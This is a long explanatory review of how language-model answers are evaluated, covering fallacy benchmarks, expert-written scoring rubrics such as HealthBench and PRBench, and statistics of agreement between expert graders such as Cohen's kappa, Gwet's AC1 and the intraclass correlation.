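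Many people get this problem wrong. Either Mary has an ace and another player has a king, or John has a queen and another player has a jack. Sally has a king. Must Mary have an ace?

The answer is no. Sally could have a king while John has the queen and someone else has the jack. But about 60% of people say yes. According to one theory of reasoning, this is because we connect Sally's king with the alternative that mentions a king, and then forget about John.

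Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, used a program based on this theory to generate 383 problems that should each tempt a person into a particular fallacy. They gave the problems unfamiliar settings, such as an alchemist studying strange substances, and asked 38 models what, if anything, followed. The study appeared at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, in 2026, but the models it tested date from early 2025 or before.

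On average, 40.6% of a model's answers were logically correct. Models with higher ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, were no more accurate on these problems, but a larger share of their errors matched the predicted human fallacy. The rank correlation was a moderate 0.36 (p = 0.0265), so a model's capability rank accounts for about 13% of the variation in its rank on human-like errors.

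Richardson and colleagues found no significant link between a model's rating and the total number of fallacies it committed. *Humans in Humans Out* (Koralus, 2023), an earlier study of classic reasoning problems, however, found that fallacies rose from 18% of answers for GPT-3 to 34% for GPT-4. The later study covers many more models, but it limited reasoning models to 2,400 tokens (words or parts of words) of working. With a higher limit, they might have caught more of their mistakes.

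Reversing the order of the premises, which doesn't affect what follows from them, turned half of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fallacies and 68% of GPT-4.5's into correct answers. People show a similar effect. But models don't always give the same answer twice, so some of these answers might have changed even if the premises had stayed in the same order.

Models learn from people's writing but do not share every human bias. Suppose that either rain or a sprinkler can make a lawn wet. If the lawn is wet and you learn that the sprinkler was on, rain becomes less likely, because the sprinkler already explains the water. People usually lower their estimate for rain too little. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026) compared more than 20 models with 48 students on problems with this structure. Most models adjusted their estimates much more than the students did. Adding irrelevant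 sentences weakened the adjustment in many models, and asking for step-by-step reasoning largely restored it.

### What an expert reader adds

Most of these tests reduce an answer to something a program can count. An expert who reads the whole answer can distinguish responses that get the same score. Two models might both say that it "cannot be determined" which drug is better, but one might explain that a single trial can't settle the matter, and the other that 0.051 is above 0.05. A test that records only the letter chosen would score them the same, though only the second shows dichotomania. The logic problems have a similar limitation, because Richardson and colleagues counted any conclusion that followed from the premises as correct, so a model could get credit for repeating a premise.

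In *Can Large Language Models Replace Statistical Software?*, Staudt (2026) gave seven models survey data from 134 Swiss schoolchildren and asked them to test whether riding a kick scooter was associated with knee pain. Staudt, who has formal training in statistics, then graded each stage of their work. All seven chose the right test, but four got the sample size wrong. One of the four, Microsoft's small model Phi 4, then built a table that didn't match the data. It still got the top grade for its interpretation and final verdict, so a benchmark that checked only the verdict would have given it full marks.

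The three strongest models, ChatGPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave a p-value of about 0.07. Staudt's software gave 0.12 because it applied a correction for small tables that the models omitted. Some statisticians consider this correction too cautious, so not every reviewer would mark the models down for omitting it. Both figures are above 0.05, so the result is "not significant" with or without the correction.

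A reviewer would also check what a model tells the children's parents. Knee pain affected 59 of the 114 scooter riders (52%) and 6 of the 20 other children (30%). The survey included too few children who didn't ride scooters to establish whether riding is associated with knee pain. A model that wrote "the result is not significant, so scooters don't affect children's knees" would be right about the significance but would still commit the fallacy of treating an inconclusive result as evidence of no effect.

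## How rubrics turn expert judgement into scores

A statistician who reads the answer about p = 0.03 can see what is wrong with it. To compare 500 answers from ten models, she also needs to record her judgements in a form she can add up. She could give each answer one overall score, rate each quality on its own scale, tick a checklist written for the question, or pick the better of two answers.

Here is what she might record in each format for the reply "The result is significant at the 5% level. There is only a 3% probability that the drug has no effect, so it works." The marks are invented.

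| Format | What she records | What she loses |
|---|---|---|
| One overall mark | 3 out of 10 | Why the reply got a 3 |
| A scale for each quality | Accuracy 1, coherence 3, clarity 5, terminology 5 (each out of 5) | Which idea was wrong |
| A checklist for this question | One item earned points and one lost them | Any fault that isn't on the list |
| Pairwise comparison | "Worse than answer B" | The reason, and whether B is any good |

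An overall mark can reflect anything the expert notices, including a good argument that nobody expected. But experts notice different things and penalise them differently. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of research on grading written legal answers, describes a German practice exam in which 15 or 16 people marked each script using a model solution but no points scheme. The highest and lowest marks for a script were 6.5 points apart on average, on a scale from 0 to 18.

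Separate scales make the expert consider each quality, but averaging the marks can hide a serious fault. The four marks in the table average 3.5 out of 5, or 70%, because good writing offsets a false claim about the odds.

*How Far Are We?* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in reports that language models wrote for a Chinese postgraduate contest in mathematical modelling. Contestants turn a practical problem into equations, solve them with code and check the results. An automatic grader marked each report out of 10 on each of four general qualities, such as rigour and practicality. One report, on tracking moving targets by radar, got 8.5, 8.5, 9 and 8.5 even though its code did not run.

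Liu and colleagues also graded the reports by stage, using criteria specific to each part of each problem. On one part of the radar problem, the report scored 10 for identifying the task, 9 for formulating it, 8.5 for its assumptions, 8.5 for building the model, 4.3 for solving it, 0 for the code and 1.5 for analysing the results. The seven scores average about 6, so someone who saw only the average would miss the broken code.

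The stage marks agreed with the marks of three student medallists much more closely than the general marks did, but the medallists had used the same stage criteria, which favours the stage marks. The general marks also came from a machine, and a human expert using the same four scales might well have tried to run the code.

### Picking the better of two answers

People often find it easier to choose between two answers than to put a number on one. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this with 51 practising lawyers. They instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to write excellent, good and intermediate answers to 30 legal tasks, such as revising a clause in a client's favour. For each task, a lawyer either scored one answer of each kind against a checklist or compared the three in pairs. Legal experts had written the checklists for Harvey, a legal AI company.

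In individual comparisons, the lawyers preferred the answer meant to be better 66.9% of the time. That answer got the higher checklist score only 54.2% of the time, counting a tie as half. Guessing would give 50%. Comparing two answers took a median of 1.9 minutes, and scoring one took a median of 4.7 minutes.

Yang and colleagues then combined the judgements of about 17 lawyers per format on each task. For the comparisons, they used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a strength, so that an answer three times as strong as another should win three out of four comparisons between them. The resulting order closely matched the intended one, with an average rank correlation of 0.908, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. For the checklists, the average was 0.150. The gap looks much wider than in the single judgements because pooling many votes turns a modest individual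 tendency into a reliable order.

This is strong evidence that those lawyers could see differences that those checklists missed. On about three quarters of the criteria, the answers being compared earned the same points. But the checklists were not designed to detect the qualities that Yang and colleagues varied, such as nuance and willingness to take a position. The better answers also tended to be longer. When Yang and colleagues reversed which answer was longer, they estimated that about two thirds of the lawyers' preference beyond chance was associated with length. That could be a bias, or a thorough legal answer could simply need more words.

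A comparison also doesn't show whether the better answer is correct. The reply about the 3% would rank above one that called the p-value the size of the effect, but neither is fit to give a patient. Nagl adds that a ranking gives students no feedback, and an answer can drop in rank just because the others improved.

### A checklist for p = 0.03

The statistician could instead decide what a good reply must contain before she reads any. Each item on her checklist has a number of points, and she records only whether the reply meets it:

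| Criterion | Points | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Explains that the calculation assumes the drug has no effect | +3 | No |
| States that the result passes the 5% threshold | +2 | Yes |
| Asks how large the effect was | +2 | No |
| Calls the p-value the probability that the drug has no effect | −4 | Yes |

The reply earns 2 − 4 = −2 points. A perfect reply would earn 7, so the score is −2/7, or about −29%.

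In general, if criterion *i* is worth *w<sub>i</sub>* points, and *I<sub>i</sub>* is 1 when the answer meets the criterion and 0 when it doesn't, the score is the sum of all the *w<sub>i</sub>I<sub>i</sub>* divided by the sum of the positive *w<sub>i</sub>*. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula, taken from an earlier medical benchmark called HealthBench, for finance and law questions.

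The penalty makes a large difference. This table gives the scores of five possible responses. The last column uses a different formula, explained below.

| Response | With the penalty | Without it | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original reply | −2/7 (−29%) | 2/7 (29%) | 2/11 (18%) |
| "The result is significant at the 5% level." | 2/7 (29%) | 2/7 (29%) | 6/11 (55%) |
| "The calculation assumes the drug has no effect. The result is significant at the 5% level, so there's a 3% chance that the drug has no effect." | 1/7 (14%) | 5/7 (71%) | 5/11 (45%) |
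| "I don't know." | 0 | 0 | 4/11 (36%) |
| A reply that meets every positive criterion and makes no mistake | 7/7 (100%) | 7/7 (100%) | 11/11 (100%) |

Without the penalty, the original reply ties with one that stops after its first, correct sentence. The reply that states the right definition and then contradicts it scores higher than both, at 71%.

The size of the penalty is also a judgement. With −2 instead of −4, the original reply would score zero, the same as "I don't know". On the scale Akyürek and colleagues gave their experts, −4 is for an error that weakens an answer but leaves it generally valid. A statistician who thinks this misreading makes the whole reply harmful would choose −8 or lower, and −8 would reduce the score to −86%.

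Evaluators also need a rule for negative scores when they average over many questions. Akyürek and colleagues include negative scores in the average and raise the result to zero only if it is negative. A model that scored −29% on one question and 100% on another would average 36%. If they raised each negative score to zero first, the model would average 50%, and a harmful answer would lower the average no more than a useless one.

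They use the rescaled score to compare types of criteria, such as accuracy and risk warnings, because on some questions all the criteria of one type are penalties, which leaves no positive points to divide by. Rescaling adds the largest possible penalty to both the points earned and the points available, so the original reply gets (−2 + 4)/(7 + 4), or 18%. This is equivalent to replacing the penalty with 4 points for not making the mistake. The order of the replies to a question stays the same, but "I don't know" now gets 36%, which would look generous to readers who don't know the formula.

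### Where the criteria come from

Three large sets of rubrics show how differently evaluators can go about writing them:

| | HealthBench | PRBench | LEGIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 5,000 health conversations | 1,100 finance and law questions | 24,406 Korean court cases |
| Author of the criteria | Physicians | Finance and law professionals | A language model, working from judgments |
| Number of criteria | 48,562 | 19,356 | One for each legal issue in the case |
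| Penalties | Yes | Yes | No |

OpenAI built HealthBench with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. According to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, part of a public library of evaluation code, physicians wrote an average of about ten criteria for each conversation. Of these criteria, 39% concern completeness, 33% accuracy, 16% awareness of context, 8% communication and 4% following instructions. An automatic grader then judges each criterion separately.

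Inspect Evals illustrates the scoring with the example of a woman with diabetes who is afraid of starting insulin. A reply can earn 5 points for explaining why doctors prescribe it, 7 for safety monitoring, 6 for addressing her fear of needles and 4 for telling her to consult her doctor about the dose. It loses 8 for inventing clinical information. A reply that covers everything but invents a fact would get 14 of 22 points, or 64%. That could be too lenient for some invented facts, such as a wrong dose that could kill her.

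As a check, a smaller version of HealthBench scores 3,671 of the conversations using only 34 criteria on which physicians agreed strongly. The benchmark also groups conversations into seven themes, including emergencies and situations where the model should ask for more information. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that models remained unreliable in both situations despite high average scores.

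Physicians who wrote their own answers without AI scored 13% on HealthBench, while the models of April 2025 scored 49%. This gap is not a reliable measure of the difference in medical knowledge, because more than a third of the criteria concern completeness, and a busy doctor may well write three good sentences where a model writes a page.

For PRBench, Scale AI recruited 182 professionals. The lawyers all had law degrees, and the finance experts had a master's degree, a professional qualification or at least six years of experience. Each expert wrote the kind of questions that they or their clients would ask, then wrote 10 to 30 criteria for each question. To weight a criterion, the expert first chose one of six levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then a number within that level's range. Weights ran from −10 to +10, excluding zero.

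Akyürek and colleagues told the experts to make each criterion objective and understandable on its own, to test one thing at a time, and to avoid penalising the same mistake twice. Another expert reviewed and edited the criteria, and a program checked them against these rules. Finally, experts who had not written the questions judged whether each criterion was accurate, relevant and well constructed, and upheld 93.9% of them. This is reassuring about the criteria that were included, but it is weak evidence that none were missing, because the reviewers judged one criterion at a time.

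All this work takes experts a long time. Nagl cites a Chinese legal benchmark in which each question, including its criteria, took about three hours of expert time. At that rate, rubrics for 24,406 court cases would take more than 73,000 hours.

*Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025) describes how a language model extracted the criteria for LEGIT from court judgments. In one case, a family sued an insurance company for payment after a death. To win, they had to show that their contract covered the death, which required a sudden, fortuitous and external accident. Lee and colleagues arrange these issues as a tree, with the claim for payment at the top, the contract below it and the conditions for coverage below that. Each issue includes what the parties argued and what the court decided.

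A model reads the facts and predicts the court's order. It gets 5 points for the right order, up to 2 for raising the issues below the top one, and up to 3 for deciding those issues as the court did. The points for raising and deciding issues are each divided equally among them.

Suppose there are four issues, and a model raises all of them but wrongly decides that the accident was not external, then gets the contract wrong and predicts the wrong order. It scores 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 out of 10. A model that correctly guesses the order without mentioning any issues scores 5. Lee and colleagues give the order half the points because predicting it is the main purpose of the task, but a lawyer preparing the case would probably learn more from the first model.

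The authors checked and corrected the 300 test cases. They left the others as the model had produced them, but inspected a sample of 50 cases containing 306 issues. About 5% of those issues rested on claims that the stated facts did not support. Seven Korean lawyers, split into two groups, also applied the rubrics to 300 issues from the test cases, and the two groups' scores agreed closely.

### Errors that nobody listed

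The checklist for p = 0.03 has no item for the claim "so it works", even though one trial can't establish that. A reply that said "The result is significant, so the drug has a large effect" would also get 2 out of 7, the same score as a correct statement about significance. The statistician could add a penalty for each of the 25 misreadings that Greenland and colleagues list, but she would then need to check every reply for all of them, and a model could still make a mistake that isn't on the list.

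Nagl describes a more serious case from Poland, where a committee sets an exam for people who want to decide appeals about public contracts. Researchers gave an automatic grader the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis, and it awarded three model-written judgments between 85 and 90 points out of 100. The committee gave them between 8 and 37 and failed all three for fundamental errors. The committee was clearly willing to let one error outweigh many correct points, which adding up points for separate items doesn't do. The grader may also have overlooked faults that a person would have found with the same criteria.

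One remedy is to define errors that fail an answer whatever else it contains. For the drug question, the statistician might cap the score at zero for any reply that misstates the odds that the drug works. Nagl recommends such rules for law exams but notes that nobody has tested whether one would have caught the Polish errors. The statistician could also add a general item, such as −4 for any other serious statistical mistake, which would cover more errors, though graders will disagree about what counts as serious.

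Adding penalties doesn't always improve the ranking. In Yang and colleagues' study, removing the deductions barely changed how well the lawyers' checklist scores matched the intended order. When GPT-5.4 did the grading, removing them improved the match substantially. The better answers had earned more points but lost much of that advantage through deductions.

### Good answers by another route

Suppose a model replies, "It depends how plausible the drug was before the trial. If most drugs like it do nothing, this one may well do nothing too, even with p = 0.03." This answer is correct and may be the most useful thing anyone could tell the patient, but it scores zero because it doesn't explain the calculation, mention the threshold or ask about the size of the effect.

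PRBench has a similar problem. One user wants to keep a bank's liquidity ratio above the legal minimum during a market shock without being forced to sell assets. A criterion worth 10 points requires four steps, including "portfolio rotation/asset sales". An answer that protected the ratio without selling anything could do what the user wanted and still lose all 10 points. An answer that gave three of the four steps would also lose all 10, which the rule that each criterion should test one thing was meant to prevent.

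In German law exams, candidates have a legal right to depart from the expected solution. The Federal Constitutional Court held in 1991 that examiners may not mark a solution wrong if it is defensible and the candidate argues it consistently, with weighty reasons. Such a solution can still earn fewer points than one with a stronger argument.

Nagl mainly suggests giving points for the argument instead of the conclusion. This works when two candidates discuss the same issue and disagree, but it is harder when they discuss different issues. In Nagl's example, question A is worth four points and decides whether question B, worth six, comes up at all. A candidate with a good argument that B doesn't arise can earn at most four points out of ten. If the examiner marks the script out of four instead, the candidate can get full marks for a much shorter answer. The examiner needs to decide in advance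 how to compare the two routes, and to read any script that takes a route nobody planned for.

German examiners are also not allowed to deduct points twice for the same error. For example, a model might misread the drug trial's standard error as 1.3 instead of 2.3, divide 5 by 1.3, and get 3.85 instead of 2.17. It might then correctly work out that 3.85 gives a p-value of about 0.0001. A checklist with one item for the ratio of 2.17 and another for the p-value of 0.03 would deduct points twice for one slip. A fairer second item would require the right p-value for whatever ratio the model had calculated. As of October 2026, Nagl had found no study that tested whether automatic graders of legal answers handle alternative routes or follow-on errors properly.

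Some unusual methods don't deserve this protection. Another report in Liu and colleagues' study got general marks of 8.5 to 9.5 for using sophisticated statistics to predict the properties of molecules, but it replaced several of the methods and thresholds the problem had specified. A client who needed those methods would be right to complain, however good the substitutes were.

### Mentioned or understood?

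A model can cover everything an expert looks for and still get most of it wrong. *ExpertLongBench* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models from 2024 and early 2025 on long professional documents, such as clinical notes and summaries of lawsuits. Experts wrote or approved a checklist for each of 11 kinds of document. The checklist for lawsuits took more than ten hours to write and has 26 items, including the legal basis of the claim and the remedy the plaintiff wanted. For each item, one language model extracted the relevant content from the answer, and another compared that content with a document written by a human expert.

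The answers included something on more than 67% of the rubric items, but the best model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, had an average F1 score of only 26.8%. F1 combines the share of items where the expert's document supports what the model wrote with the share where the model's answer contains what the expert wrote. For summaries of companies' environmental and social reports, answers that covered more items tended to score lower.

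An item counts towards the second share only if the answer contains the expert's content, so a model that names two of three remedies gets no credit for that item. The low score therefore doesn't mean that the other 73% was false. Still, a reader who skimmed one of these documents for the expected headings would think it much better than it is.

Checklist writers can help by putting the facts into the criterion. "Mentions the remedy" gives credit for any remedy, while "States that the plaintiff wanted an order to reopen the school" gives credit only for the right one. LEGIT addresses the problem by scoring coverage and correctness separately, although a model still gets 2/*N* points for raising an issue and deciding it wrongly. When Lee and colleagues trained a small model to maximise its LEGIT score, it got more of the court's conclusions right but raised fewer issues.

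Nagl also suggests the grader quote the passage that earns each point, so that someone can check the grading. A quotation isn't enough by itself, because a student may state a rule only to reject it.

### Standards that stay unwritten

Even with a precise checklist, the grader must decide whether a reply that says only "The result is significant" has stated that the result passes the 5% threshold, and whether "You should also look at the confidence interval" counts as asking how large the effect was. Two statisticians could easily disagree on these questions, and their scores for the same reply could then differ by 4 of the 7 points without either of them misreading it.

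According to Nagl, research on law exams suggests that graders often interpret the same criteria differently. Sharing criteria did not make marking consistent unless the graders also discussed how to apply them. Marks also rise with length, neat handwriting and legal jargon, none of which is likely to appear in the criteria.

The statisticians could start by marking the same ten replies and comparing their decisions. If they agree that the confidence interval counts, they should write that into the criterion and recheck every reply they have already marked. Lee and colleagues gave their lawyers a similar written rule. If a plaintiff had given several specific reasons why a penalty was too harsh, a model could get credit for raising the issue of harshness even if it left out those reasons. Such a rule makes the marking more consistent, but it gives the model credit for a vaguer argument than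 the plaintiff's.

Some qualities are hard to write down. An experienced lawyer may find one brief more persuasive than another without being able to say in advance what would make it so, and Yang and colleagues think this may partly explain why their lawyers did better with comparisons. Some German graders set aside a pool of points for their overall impression. Nagl opposes this in automatic grading because a second grader can't check where the points came from. He would accept a smaller pool, perhaps a tenth of the total, if the grader gives a written reason for every point. Nagl develops rubric-based graders and acknowledges that this may affect the review's conclusions.

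## How agreement between expert graders is measured

Two statisticians can apply the same checklist to the same answer and reach different verdicts. To measure how often this happens, evaluators have at least two experts grade the same answers without seeing each other's marks. If the experts often disagree, a model's score depends partly on who graded its answers.

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of answers that get the same verdict from both graders. Suppose two statisticians grade 100 answers about p = 0.03. They both accept 46, both reject 46, and disagree on the other eight, each accepting four that the other rejects, so their agreement is 92%.

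Luck would produce some of this. Each statistician accepted half of the replies, so if both had tossed coins, they would still have matched about half the time. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The chance agreement is the product of the two graders' shares of acceptances plus the product of their shares of rejections. Here that is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.84. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that.

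Many studies describe kappa values in words using Landis and Koch's scale, which runs from "slight" (up to 0.20) through "fair" (up to 0.40), "moderate" (up to 0.60) and "substantial" (up to 0.80) to "almost perfect". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch admitted the cut-offs were arbitrary.

### When nearly every answer is good

Now suppose the model is better. The statisticians both accept 90 replies, both reject two, and again split on eight, four each way. They still agree on 92%, but kappa falls to 0.29:

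| | Half the replies accepted | Most replies accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 46 | 90 |
| Both reject | 46 | 2 |
| Split | 8 | 8 |
| Percent agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Chance agreement, for kappa | 50% | 88.7% |
| Kappa | 0.84 | 0.29 |
| Chance agreement, for AC1 | 50% | 11.3% |
| AC1 | 0.84 | 0.91 |

Each statistician now accepts 94 of the 100 replies. Two people who each accepted 94 at random would agree 88.7% of the time (0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06), which leaves little room to do better than chance. Statisticians call this the prevalence problem, or the kappa paradox.

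The last two rows use AC1, a coefficient by the statistician Kilem Gwet. It has the same formula as kappa but a different estimate of chance agreement. With two possible verdicts, the estimate is 2*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the average share of acceptances, and it cannot exceed 50%. The idea is that graders guess only on difficult answers, and that a lopsided split of verdicts suggests they seldom had to guess. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017) compares the two coefficients on gradings of clinical trials and recommends AC1 over kappa for lopsided data.

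But the low kappa reflects disagreement about which replies are bad. Of the ten replies that at least one statistician rejected, both rejected only two. Both statisticians put the share of good replies at 94%, so a reader can be fairly confident in that figure, but can't rely on either statistician to identify the bad replies.

AC1 can be high even when graders agree no more often than they would by chance. If each statistician rejected six replies at random, they would agree about 88.7% of the time, giving a kappa of 0 and an AC1 of 0.87. Kappa, however, is very unstable when rejections are rare. If the statisticians had agreed on three rejections instead of two, with each still rejecting six replies, kappa would have risen from 0.29 to 0.47.

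Kappa can also be higher when one grader is more lenient than the other. If the same statistician had accepted the reply in all eight disagreements, that statistician would have accepted 98 replies and the other 90, and kappa would be slightly higher, at 0.31. *Degenerative findings in lumbar spine MRI* calls this the second kappa paradox.

The choice of coefficient noticeably affects published results. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, one pair of clinicians diagnosing a personality disorder had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757. These count as "moderate" and "substantial" agreement on the Landis and Koch scale, but that scale is for kappa, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* advises against applying it to AC1.

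The prevalence problem also affects reviews of language models. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) had ten physicians judge whether answers from five models were correct. On average, two physicians agreed on 84.1% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.61. The gap between percentage agreement and kappa was widest for the two weakest models, which got only about one answer in seven right. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), four raters recorded how far each model had come to recognise that a user was unwell. The raters agreed most on the four models that never got beyond the first stage, but a chance-corrected measure of agreement for those models was below zero.

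A reader needs at least the percent agreement, an agreement coefficient, and the share of answers that the graders accepted. With only one of these figures, it's hard to tell whether the graders disagreed or the answers were nearly all alike.

### Marks out of five and panels of graders

Kappa treats every disagreement as equally bad. This makes sense for "met" and "not met", but not for marks, where a 3 and a 4 are nearly the same verdict. Suppose two graders give four answers these marks:

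| Answer | First grader | Second grader | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The two graders match on only two of the four, and ordinary kappa is 0.38. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. In its most common form, the penalty is the square of the difference, so a gap of two marks counts four times as much as a gap of one. The average squared difference here is 0.5. Comparing every mark from the first grader with every mark from the second gives an average of 3, the disagreement expected by chance. Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 0.5/3 = 0.83.

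Krippendorff's alpha is also 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, but it estimates expected disagreement by pooling all the graders' marks. For these four answers, it is 0.85. It works for any number of graders, for both categories and marks, and when some ratings are missing, which is common because experts are expensive. In *MATRI* (2026), a study of a maternal-health assistant, all three experts rated only about 31% of the answers. Two rated another 42%, and the rest had one rater. Using Fleiss' kappa, the usual extension of kappa to three or more graders, would have meant discarding the partly rated answers.

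For numerical marks, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC). It is the share of the variation in marks that comes from differences between the answers, rather than from differences between graders or random inconsistency. Papers label its different versions with codes such as ICC(2,1) and ICC(2,k). A first number of 2 usually means that a consistently harsh grader lowers the result, while a 3 usually means that consistent harshness has no effect.

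The second part of the code is "1" if the ICC describes one grader's marks and "k" if it describes the average of the whole panel's marks. The choice can change the result a lot. Averaging cancels out some of the graders' individual quirks, so if the ICC for one grader is *r*, the ICC for the average of *k* graders is *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). In the delusions study, the ICC for the main outcome was 0.82 for one rater and 0.95 for the average of all four.

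| Measure | Typical use |
|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Two graders, separate categories |
| Fleiss' kappa | Three or more graders, separate categories, no gaps |
| Weighted kappa | Two graders, ordered marks |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of graders, any type of mark, gaps allowed |
| Intraclass correlation | Numerical marks, from one grader or a panel |
| Gwet's AC1 | Categories where most verdicts are the same |

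### How much experts agree

In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), three specialists read each of 24 research papers on a virus that might cause breast cancer and answered multiple-choice questions about it. At least two of the three gave the same answer 92% of the time (310 of 336), but Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.34.

A majority among three people is easy to reach by chance. On a yes-or-no question, at least two must agree, even if all three answer at random. With four options, as in the questions about whether a paper met a criterion for causing cancer, random answers would produce a majority 62.5% of the time. Lopsided answers may also have lowered alpha, since the researchers chose all 24 papers from a set they had already judged relevant.

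The researchers decided that alpha, the standard measure, gave too much weight to a single differing answer, so they designed their own measure, the share of pairs of answers that match. The median was 100%, so all three experts usually agreed. But this measure doesn't correct for chance, and the researchers adopted it after alpha gave a poor result. The experts directly contradicted each other on only four of the 336 occasions, which is the researchers' best evidence that the disagreements were mild.

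The finance and law professionals behind PRBench judged nearly all of its criteria sound, but they still disagreed about how to apply them. When Akyürek and colleagues had two experts use the criteria to grade answers from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 101 tasks, the experts' agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.59. If the answers met about half of the criteria, this kappa would mean the experts disagreed on about one criterion in five.

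Agreement also depends on which quality the experts are grading. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated 60 emotional-support replies from language models. Their weighted kappa was 0.80 for how well a reply soothed the user, 0.69 for how well it helped the user see the problem differently, and 0.40 for a quality the study calls "endorse". With only 60 replies, the last figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.64. The German physicians agreed far less about how difficult a question was (alpha 0.21) than about whether an answer was correct (0.60).

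In *Anesthesiologists' Assessment of the Correctness, Completeness, and Coherence of ChatGPT Answers*, Werry, Barry and colleagues (2026) asked 26 anaesthesiologists, including four trainees, to rate GPT-4's answers from 1 to 5. The answers, from spring 2024, covered ten questions that patients ask before surgery, each put to the model with and without an introductory sentence.

| Quality | ICC for the 26-person average | 95% confidence interval |
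|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.64 | 0.37 to 0.83 |
| Completeness | 0.66 | 0.40 to 0.84 |
| Coherence | 0.59 | 0.27 to 0.81 |

The intervals overlap so much that the order of the three qualities means little. Werry and colleagues call this moderate agreement between anaesthesiologists, but the figures describe the average of 26 people. Applying the formula for averages in reverse gives an ICC of only about 0.05 to 0.07 for one anaesthesiologist. At that level, a single colleague's ranking of these answers would be almost useless for predicting how the whole department would rank them.

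This doesn't mean the anaesthesiologists' marks were very different. Most of the answers had a median mark between 3 and 4, and when answers are so similar in quality, even small differences between graders are large compared with the differences between answers. ICCs were much higher in *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026). Averages of five experts' marks had ICCs from 0.75 for instructions on taking a medicine to 0.94 for Western diagnoses, which correspond to about 0.37 and 0.76 for one expert.

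### Statisticians reading statistics

No large study seems to have measured how well statisticians agree about the statistical explanations of language models. The nearest evidence comes from research papers written by people. Jones, Barnett and Vagenas (2025), in *Linear regression reporting practices for health researchers, a cross-sectional meta-research study*, recruited 40 statisticians to review 95 health papers that used linear regression, with two statisticians reading each paper. Some of the results were:

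| What the statisticians looked for | Papers that had it | Agreement | Gwet's coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degrees of freedom | 8% | 92% | 0.91 |
| Regression coefficients | 81% | 85% | 0.78 |
| Confidence intervals | 46% | 85% | 0.71 |
| An interpretation of the size of the effects | 23% | 65% | 0.43 |
| A discussion of their scientific importance | 31% | 48% | 0.27 |
| The number of observations in each model | 47% | 57% | 0.16 |

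The statisticians agreed much more about what a paper reported than about how well it interpreted the results. The figures for degrees of freedom are less impressive than they look because hardly any papers reported degrees of freedom, so two statisticians who always answered "no" would have agreed every time. These figures match those for the 100 replies with 90 joint acceptances, for a similar reason. Confidence intervals are a fairer test because about half of the papers had them, and agreement was still 85%.

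The number of observations is an exception because it seems simple to look up, but many papers were unclear about it, and statisticians sometimes differed over whether to count information from the text, the tables or both. Reviewers could also disagree in this way about a vague answer from a language model.

### Where physicians' disagreement comes from

HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations, has enough repeated grading to study why experts disagree. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians. Each verdict records whether a reply met one of 34 criteria. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases, where a case is one reply paired with one criterion.

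Borgohain and Mariathas divided the variation in the verdicts into three parts:

| Source | Share of variation |
|---|---|
| The physician | 2.4% |
| The criterion | 15.8% |
| Everything else | 81.8% |

The physician's share is small because few physicians were consistently strict or lenient. Removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points, so replacing harsh graders would barely improve agreement.

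The 81.8% includes both unexplained disagreement and real differences in quality, because the analysis did not separate out the individual cases. If every physician agrees that one reply meets a criterion and another does not, that difference still counts toward the 81.8%.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the 81.8% comes from physicians disagreeing about the same case. Physicians judged a criterion met 77% of the time, so two unrelated verdicts would differ in about 2 × 0.77 × 0.23 = 35% of cases. The actual rate of disagreement was 22.5%, a little under two thirds of that. Disagreement about the same case therefore accounts for about 60 of the 81.8 percentage points, and differences between cases account for about 20. The same calculation gives a chance-corrected agreement of about 0.36, which is low for criteria that OpenAI had selected because physicians agreed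 on them.

Missing information was one of the few factors clearly associated with disagreement. For 8,526 of the cases, physicians had separately agreed on a label for the kind of uncertainty in the conversation. Physicians split on 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.2% where there was no uncertainty and 13.4% where the medical evidence itself was unsettled. The last figure may be low because physicians agreed that the evidence was unsettled and wanted the reply to acknowledge it.

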